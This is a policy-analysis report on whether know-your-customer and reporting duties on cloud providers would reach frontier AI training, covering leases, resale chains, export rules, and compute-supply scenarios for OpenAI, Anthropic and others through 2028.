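Mistaking leases for purchases is the error most likely to mislead people from now on. Epoch AI wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs, which was a fair reading of the reports at the time. The filing later showed that Anthropic was leasing them for five years. Anyone still relying on the earlier reports would conclude that Anthropic is moving to its own hardware, when it is mostly changing whom it rents from.

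## Which arrangements a duty on cloud providers would reach

A developer that clearly rents its chips can still escape verification if its supplier does not legally count as a provider, or if the supplier does not have to check that kind of customer. The main American proposal, from January 2024, would have covered almost none of the training runs tallied earlier because it exempted American customers. Without that exemption, it would cover ordinary cloud rentals and campuses that a cloud company runs, but not in-house training and possibly not Anthropic's chip leases.

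### Providers and customers in the 2024 proposal

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defines infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the usual legal term for rented computing. An IaaS product provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources", on which customers can run software of their choice. Customers typically control the operating system and applications but not most of the hardware. The definition includes "dedicated" machines, which are reserved for a single customer.

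A US IaaS provider is any US person that offers an IaaS product. "US person" includes companies organized under American law and anyone located in the United States, but Commerce excluded American providers' foreign subsidiaries. American resellers also count as providers. A customer is anyone who contracts with a provider to open or keep an account.

Providers would have to find out whether each customer was foreign and, if so, verify its identity. The rule would not apply to an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who has substantial control of the customer or owns at least 25% of it.

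Providers would also have to report some training runs. If a provider knew, or had reason to know, that a foreign person's transaction could lead to the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks, it would have 15 days to tell Commerce. The report would include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected dates, the type of chip and the security measures protecting the model. Commerce left the size threshold to later rules.

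Counting Google's models as American, only three of the 27 runs in the fuller tally had a foreign developer: Mistral's two and Aramco's Metabrain. Their share of the FLOP in runs with an estimate is

4.3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1.66 × 10²⁷ ≈ 2.6%.

The proposal would have covered even these only if their developers had rented from an American provider. Adding the four Chinese models on Epoch AI's list would bring the maximum to seven of 31 runs.

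Commerce stopped taking comments on its proposed rule in April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final one. In 2026 Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the proposal as awaiting a decision. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the stated basis for the training reports and for making foreign resellers verify their customers. The basic identity checks rely on an earlier order from January 2021, so Commerce could still finalize those checks.

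### Duties that do not depend on renting

Executive Order 14110 also directed Commerce to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The owner had to give its location and total computing power, whether or not it rented the cluster to anyone. Until Commerce set other criteria, a cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. In H100s, that is

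10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) ≈ 101,000 chips.

At the H100's 8-bit speed, about 50,000 chips would be enough to reach the threshold, but the order did not specify which speed to use. Colossus 1, with 100,000 chips in September 2024, was therefore just below the threshold or well above it, depending on the speed used.

A cluster report would have shown that Colossus or New Carlisle existed, but not who was using it or for what. The order left that to a separate duty, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, whoever owned the hardware. Both duties ended when the order was revoked.

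The European Union has a similar duty on developers in force. Under its AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP of training, or after the company learns that it will. This duty applies whether the company owns or rents its chips.

A California bill, SB 1047, came closer to Egan and Heim's proposal. It would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer, American or foreign, that bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

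### Current US rules on remote access

Since then, the US has acted mainly through export controls on chips, which for years did not apply to cloud computing. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opinion, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the exception in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires exporters to have a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies from China, Macau, or other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data center takes on such companies as customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers must also investigate their customers,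 including who owns or controls them.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

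12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

At 34% of their rated speed, that many chips would take almost three years to complete Kimi K3's estimated pretraining. The rule therefore applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model. BIS adds up the capacity of data centers that operate as a linked system, but a customer could rent from several unconnected ones. Moonshot would need about a dozen to pretrain K3 in 90 days while staying below the threshold at each. A run spread across that many sites would be hard to manage.

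This amounts to customer verification, but only for customers from certain countries. Because the duty attaches to the chips, it applies to non-American data-center operators. BIS had already imposed a similar requirement in January 2026, when it published a rule in the Federal Register that made some chip sales to China conditional on customer checks against unauthorized remote access.

The November rule covers exports and later transfers abroad, so it seems to leave out chips that stay in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate has its own version, which IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticizes for defining cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. In late July, Freshfields'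 *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the legislation as still moving through Congress. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Six arrangements under the same definitions

The table applies the 2024 definitions without the exemption for American customers, to show what a broader duty on providers could reach.

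| Arrangement | Example | Provider | Customer | Who can see the scale of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud rental | GPT-5 on Azure | Microsoft | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Dedicated campus run by a cloud | New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | Amazon |
| Chip lease in a third party's building | Lake Mariner | Unclear, possibly Fluidstack | Anthropic | Anthropic; its suppliers see only power use and chip numbers |
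| Neocloud capacity resold by a hyperscaler | CoreWeave's chips, rented through Microsoft | CoreWeave and Microsoft | Microsoft, then the end user | Each supplier sees the part it sells |
| In-house training | Grok 4 at Colossus | None | None | SpaceXAI |
| Foreign state's cluster | Alps in Switzerland | None under the US definition | Mostly research projects | The supercomputing center |

A campus for one developer still counts as a cloud rental if a cloud company runs it, because the definition includes dedicated machines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) mentions managed data centers that host computers for a single client in its discussion of the proposal's scope. A landlord that supplies only the building is probably not a provider. In one of Commerce's examples, an American company has to report a training run it does for a foreign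 customer on hardware in someone else's building.

At Lake Mariner, the definition is hard to apply because no single company sells Anthropic a complete computing service. AI XPV, which leases the chips to Anthropic, is more like an equipment-leasing company than a cloud provider. Commerce wanted to include any service in which customers pay a third party for access to hardware they do not manage or control. Fluidstack, as the operator, might qualify under that definition, but Anthropic could reply that it controls the chips, since it leases them and its own software assigns work to them.

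To be sure of covering such leases, a regulator would need to name them in the rule and require the operator to keep usage records.

When Microsoft resells CoreWeave's capacity, Microsoft would have to verify its customer and CoreWeave would have to verify Microsoft, but the proposal did not require anyone to add up a developer's use across suppliers. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition of a provider "ignores market realities on customer information access", which is a fair criticism in the case of resale chains.

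Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The lower figure applies if there are no domestic resellers, while the higher one includes every American telecommunications reseller, most of which probably do not sell computing. American providers would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers, such as the Chinese intermediaries that sold access to Amazon's cloud, verified their own customers. If a reseller failed to do so, the provider would have 30 days to end the relationship.

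In-house training normally involves no customer, but Google DeepMind could be an exception. DeepMind's British subsidiary is a foreign person under the proposal, so if Google supplied it with computing under a contract, Google might have to report DeepMind's training to Commerce. Commerce probably did not intend this, and Google could avoid the requirement by having an American subsidiary do the training.

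The 2024 proposal would not apply to Alps, because the Swiss public center that runs it is not a US person and the machine is not on American soil. The November 2026 rule could apply, because Alps uses Nvidia chips. The center might need a license if it gave a Chinese company more than the permitted amount of computing. Neither measure would make a Chinese state center report to the US that it uses Huawei chips.

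### Does it matter that the duty misses owners?

A duty on cloud providers would not reach developers that own their hardware, which have done much of the largest-scale training. Training runs on developers' own hardware account for at least two-thirds of the FLOP in the fuller tally. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI also had about half of the combined capacity of the five large American developers at the end of 2025.

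The duty could also encourage more developers to buy chips. The 15,000 GB200s needed to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days use about 0.032 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's typical cost, buying the cluster would take

0.032 GW × $44 billion per GW ≈ $1.4 billion.

A frontier developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could afford that, although it would also need a site with enough power.

Supporters of customer verification can reply that few companies own hardware on this scale and the government already knows who they are. A regulator does not need a cloud company to report that Google or SpaceXAI trains large models, and a new owner would find it hard to hide billions of dollars' worth of chips and a large power connection. But a regulator that knows SpaceXAI exists cannot tell from that when one of its runs passes 10²⁶ FLOP. Egan and Heim wanted compute providers to identify developers and to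 act as a checkpoint for future safety rules, and a list of known owners cannot serve the second purpose.

This reply still relies on a weaker form of the premise, that nearly everyone else rents. The weaker premise is consistent with the count of runs, but it does not support the claim that clouds host most frontier training measured in FLOP.

Another reply is that customer verification is meant to find unknown customers, and for that purpose it hardly matters that Google trains in-house. The 2024 proposal was mainly about foreign hackers, who can rent servers for an attack and then quickly switch to others. The possible warning signs Egan and Heim list include unclear funding and requests for far more computing than leading models usually need. They also considered an AI system trying to rent computing for itself.

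That reply replaces the premise about frontier training with a different one, that newcomers rent computing capacity. xAI rented at first, but DeepSeek started with a hedge fund's cluster. These two cases do not show how common either route is, and neither do the shares of FLOP and capacity estimated earlier, because well-known companies dominate them.

Looking for newcomers also requires a low compute threshold. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below a frontier threshold or clearly above it, so that providers would have few borderline cases to check. But a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would probably have missed K3, which is a strong model.

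Lawmakers could also give owners their own reporting duty, as Executive Order 14110 did. This duty would not depend on frontier AI being trained on rented capacity, because the regulator would learn of large clusters and training runs whether or not anyone rented the chips. Cloud records would still help check what renters reported, but not what owners reported.

Despite that weakness, a duty on owners is the best answer to the objection because it covers the developers that a cloud duty misses. It would also cover Anthropic's chip leases, since some company has to acquire or possess the racks even if no company involved legally counts as a cloud provider.

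## Contracts and forecasts for 2027 to 2030

OpenAI and Anthropic will probably still rent most of their computing at the end of 2028, but who will supply it is much less certain. At the end of 2025, hyperscaler clouds provided about 45% of the capacity of the five large American developers. That share could stay the same or fall by more than half, depending on how current contracts turn out.

### What is due to come online

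Anthropic has the most detailed public timeline. Parekh, drawing on The Information, gives its capacity as 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. Epoch AI also cites outside forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI would each have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have given less detail about their laboratories' future capacity.

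| Developer | Capacity | Timing | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle contract worth about $300 billion | About five years from 2027 | Known mainly from press reports |
| OpenAI | First 800 megawatts in Ohio | 2028, with more until 2032 | Permits and financing |
| OpenAI | 10 gigawatts of chips designed with Broadcom | By the end of 2029 | A plan announced in 2025; the chips' owner is unclear |
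| Anthropic | Up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon | Over ten years from 2026 | The payments have a minimum, but 5 gigawatts is a maximum |
| Anthropic | 5 gigawatts of TPUs from Google and Broadcom | Mostly 2027 to 2031 | Price, delivery and financing |
| Anthropic | About 401 megawatts in Kentucky | 2027 and 2028 | Construction |
| Google | About 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX | Until June 2029 | Either side can leave early |
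| Meta | CoreWeave contract worth $14.2 billion | Until the end of 2031 | CoreWeave's ability to deliver |
| Meta | About 2 gigawatts at Hyperion | By 2030 | Construction; the figure dates from 2025 |
| SpaceXAI | About 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2 | No date | SpaceX rents part of the site to others |

Anthropic (2026) announced the Amazon and TPU figures in May. inter.capital's *meet the father of claude* reports that Broadcom will supply about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027 through 2031. Those 3.5 gigawatts are probably part of the 5 gigawatts.

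Some of this capacity will probably arrive late. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule.

### How much of Anthropic's capacity is firm

Anthropic's second amendment, filed on November 10, raised the company's total commitments from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of this to come before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

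According to the first amendment, $213.8 billion, or 24% of the total at the time, was in arrangements with "exercisable termination rights or contingent conditions prior to commencement". The conditions include a supplier's ability to obtain financing, buildings or regulatory approval. The Nscale and Lambda contracts could account for up to $79.5 billion of the $213.8 billion. AMD's commitment also has conditions on price and financing.

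Only $4.3 billion of the conditional amount is due by September 2027, so the other $209.5 billion comes later. Between then and the end of 2030, Anthropic expects to pay about $381 billion in total. If the conditional payments are spread over time like the others, they make up about a quarter of that. If they all fall before 2031, they make up

209.5 ÷ 381 ≈ 55%.

Anthropic's commitments for 2027 are much firmer than those for 2028 to 2030. But even a firm commitment only requires Anthropic to pay for the capacity a supplier delivers, and doesn't guarantee that the supplier will deliver it on time.

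Cape Fear Advisors points out that either side can begin terminating the SpaceX agreements about nine months before most of the conditional payments start. Anthropic says it will replace short-term capacity with Anthropic Direct, but in 2027 it could lose SpaceX's chips before enough of the replacement is running.

### OpenAI's turn from building to leasing

When OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025, it planned to build data centers with partners. In February 2026, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, reported that delays at Stargate were pushing OpenAI to look for cloud capacity instead. In March it reported that OpenAI and Oracle were reconsidering an expansion in Texas, and then that OpenAI was shifting from building data centers to leasing. By June, Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, described the Ohio lease talks as completing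 that shift.

OpenAI's turn to leasing matters less for customer verification than it might seem, because OpenAI was already Oracle's customer at Abilene, the main Stargate site. Leasing does make OpenAI less likely to own its computing capacity, as xAI does. The main exception is the chips OpenAI is designing with Broadcom, which it could buy itself.

### Why developers might leave the clouds

Anthropic's costs give it a reason to change suppliers. Compute cost it 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48 cents in the second, mainly because of expensive short-term capacity. Forlini quotes Anthropic as expecting Anthropic Direct to be "a growing share" of its compute investments and to bring "long-term economic advantages". The third-quarter figures show that long contracts are cheaper than short ones, but not that leasing chips directly is cheaper than a long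 contract with Amazon or Google.

Direct leasing also makes developers less dependent on competitors, and it suits custom chips. A cloud provider has little reason to stock a chip that only OpenAI uses, so the buyer has to be OpenAI, a leasing vehicle or a cloud provider with a long contract.

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone aim for their financing platform to support more than 20 gigawatts for frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, through 2028. The first deal covers only a little over 1 gigawatt.

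### Why they might keep renting from them

Cloud providers pay for chips and buildings in advance, which helps developers that are short of capital. Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Its main evidence is that investors provided nearly $50 billion of debt for a program Anthropic had announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. This is good evidence that a developer can lease on a large scale without owning much, but weaker evidence that lenders trust developers on their own, since Broadcom backed most of the debt for the chips.

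Demand is also hard to predict. Anthropic has to arrange capacity years ahead, and Dario Amodei has said the company plans around a low-growth case, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts. Short rentals let it add capacity if demand turns out higher, without committing to pay for that capacity for years.

The need for speed favors providers that already have a working site. In *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, Vaughan reports that Anthropic is pressing its partners to finish data centers sooner because each server could be very profitable. Parekh estimates the gain from each month saved at $1.3 billion. These incentives explain why Anthropic would pay SpaceX a high price while its own leased sites are under construction.

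Local opposition has a similar effect. In November 2026, American voters approved dozens of ballot measures to limit data centers and other AI infrastructure (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). OpenAI responded by promising to pay for grid upgrades, use less power at peak times and publish its plans before construction. Opposition can block a leased campus as easily as one owned by Amazon, so a company benefits more from having existing sites than from being a cloud provider.

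### Whether neoclouds can deliver

Doubts about financing are more serious for neoclouds than for Anthropic. Patience reports that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield about 15%, while Anthropic's chip-leasing vehicle pays 8.5% on its unprotected debt. Nvidia said in November that its support for neoclouds would be "disciplined and selective", and that its commitments would apply only once a neocloud had its own financing and had capacity running.

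Nscale is an extreme case. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Nscale's contract with Anthropic is worth about 23 times Nscale's revenue each year, so Nscale can't finance the project from its existing business.

Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. Musk has a reason to exaggerate because he runs a competing compute seller that has other income, but CoreWeave's bond yield suggests borrowing has become difficult. If the smaller neoclouds fail, developers will probably replace them with hyperscalers, SpaceX or direct leases.

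### Three scenarios for the end of 2028

The scenarios start from end-2025 estimates of 2.93 million H100e at OpenAI and Anthropic, counted as rented, and 3.19 million at the other three, which makes the rented share 48%. Neoclouds supplied at most about 6% of the rented capacity, so hyperscaler clouds, including Oracle, supplied about 45% of the total.

Growth here means growth in power capacity, assuming that better chips help every developer equally. Anthropic's timeline implies that its capacity will grow about elevenfold between 2025 and 2028. If OpenAI has 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and grows in 2028 at the rate Anthropic plans for that year, it will reach 19 gigawatts, ten times its 2025 capacity.

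For the in-house developers, a rough guide is Epoch AI's estimate that the world's computing capacity is tripling each year. OpenAI got fourfold growth in computing from threefold growth in power, so chip improvements contributed a factor of about 1.33 a year. Without them, three years of the world's growth comes to

(3 ÷ 1.33)³ ≈ 11.

Tenfold growth is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for both groups.

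| | End of 2025 | Clouds keep their share | Direct leases replace much of it | In-house grows fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of OpenAI and Anthropic | – | 10× | 10× | 6.5× |
| Growth of the other three | – | 10× | 10× | 15× |
| Hyperscaler clouds' part of rented capacity | 94% | 94% | 40% | 79% |
| **Rented share of all five** | 48% | 48% | 48% | 28% |
| **Hyperscaler clouds' share of all five** | 45% | 45% | 19% | 22% |

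The clouds would keep their share only if Anthropic left SpaceX, the Nscale and Lambda contracts collapsed, and Anthropic Direct stayed small.

If direct leases replaced much of the cloud capacity, they would provide half of what OpenAI and Anthropic rent, and neoclouds and SpaceX would provide a tenth. Direct leases would supply about 17 gigawatts, slightly less than the Broadcom platform's goal. The total rented share would stay at 48%, or fall to 24% if a regulator counted direct leases as ownership.

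In the in-house scenario, OpenAI and Anthropic reach their planned 2027 capacity a year late. The other three grow tenfold, and their parent companies also increase the laboratories' share of chips by half. For DeepMind, that would mean going from 46% of Google's running chips to 69%. The rented share is

(2.93 × 6.5) ÷ (2.93 × 6.5 + 3.19 × 15) ≈ 28%.

Hyperscaler clouds supply 79% of this, the same as their share of the known contracts with companies that rent out computing.

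The rented share could also rise. It would reach 69% if OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing grew fourfold a year and the others' grew threefold. In the first two scenarios, it would be about seven percentage points higher if Meta's laboratory rented 43% of its computing.

Anthropic's contracts already resemble the direct-lease scenario. Its $125.2 billion of chip rent averages about $25 billion a year over five years, while its minimum payments to the three clouds are about $34 billion a year. OpenAI is closer to the first scenario, at least until someone buys the chips for Ohio. The in-house scenario has the least support from known contracts, but Google could move toward it by reallocating chips it owns.

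### Training across several sites or many small suppliers

All three scenarios assume that developers use large suppliers. In principle, a developer could avoid large suppliers by spreading a training run over many small ones. Whether this is practical depends on how the sites are connected.

A large developer can already spread a training run near the frontier across several of its own data centers. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had pretrained GPT-4.5 in several data centers at once. That run used between an eighth and nearly half of Grok 4's compute, depending on the estimate.

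Training over ordinary internet connections is much further behind. Normally, chips exchange updates after every training step. To reduce the traffic, each site can train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with the others'. Prime Intellect, an American startup, did this for INTELLECT-1 in 2024. Exchanging updates every 100 steps and sending 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers cuts traffic by a factor of

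100 × 4 = 400.

INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and learned from 1 trillion tokens, so it took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. In May 2025 Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model it trained with reinforcement learning on computers around the world, but it started from an existing model and did no new pretraining. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is among the largest public examples of pretraining over the internet. With 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, it took

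6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Compute rose about eightfold in the 16 months after INTELLECT-1, or roughly fivefold a year, which is also the growth rate at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but the gap with the frontier does not appear to be closing. If fivefold annual growth continued, internet-based runs would still reach a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP around the middle of 2029.

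A developer trying to hide a run of that size from suppliers by keeping each order below the November 2026 export rule's threshold would also need about 50 suppliers to rent the 38,000 H100s for 90 days, even if the slow connections wasted no computing time. For the next few years, splitting the run between two or three large clouds is a more realistic way to keep any one supplier from seeing its full size.

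### Events that would distinguish the scenarios

| Date | Event to watch | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Anthropic's first reports as a public company show how much new capacity is in service, and from whom | Mostly cloud capacity supports the first scenario; mostly leased capacity supports the second |
| January to May 2027 | Anthropic or SpaceX gives notice on their agreements | Depends on who leaves and why |
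| Summer 2027 | Lenders have released about $24 billion for Anthropic's leased TPUs | Direct leasing is on schedule |
| End of 2027 | OpenAI has at least 10 gigawatts, and Anthropic about 9.5 | Falling well short supports the in-house scenario |
| Late 2027 to 2028 | TeraWulf delivers the Kentucky campus, and Nscale finds financing or fails | Delivery in Kentucky supports direct leasing; failure at Nscale strengthens the largest suppliers |
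| 2028 | The first part of the Ohio campus opens, with a known chip owner | A cloud owner supports the first scenario; a leasing vehicle supports the second |
| Each quarter | Alphabet reports how it divides computing between Google Cloud and its own use | A falling Cloud share may support the in-house scenario |

The SpaceX agreements will provide one of the earliest signs of whether other arrangements are replacing rented cloud capacity. If Anthropic leaves because its leased TPUs are running, direct leasing is replacing it. If SpaceX takes the chips back to train Grok, it is expanding its in-house capacity with chips it had rented out. Colossus would have the same number of chips in both cases, so to tell them apart, outsiders would need to know which company gave notice and who used the chips afterward.
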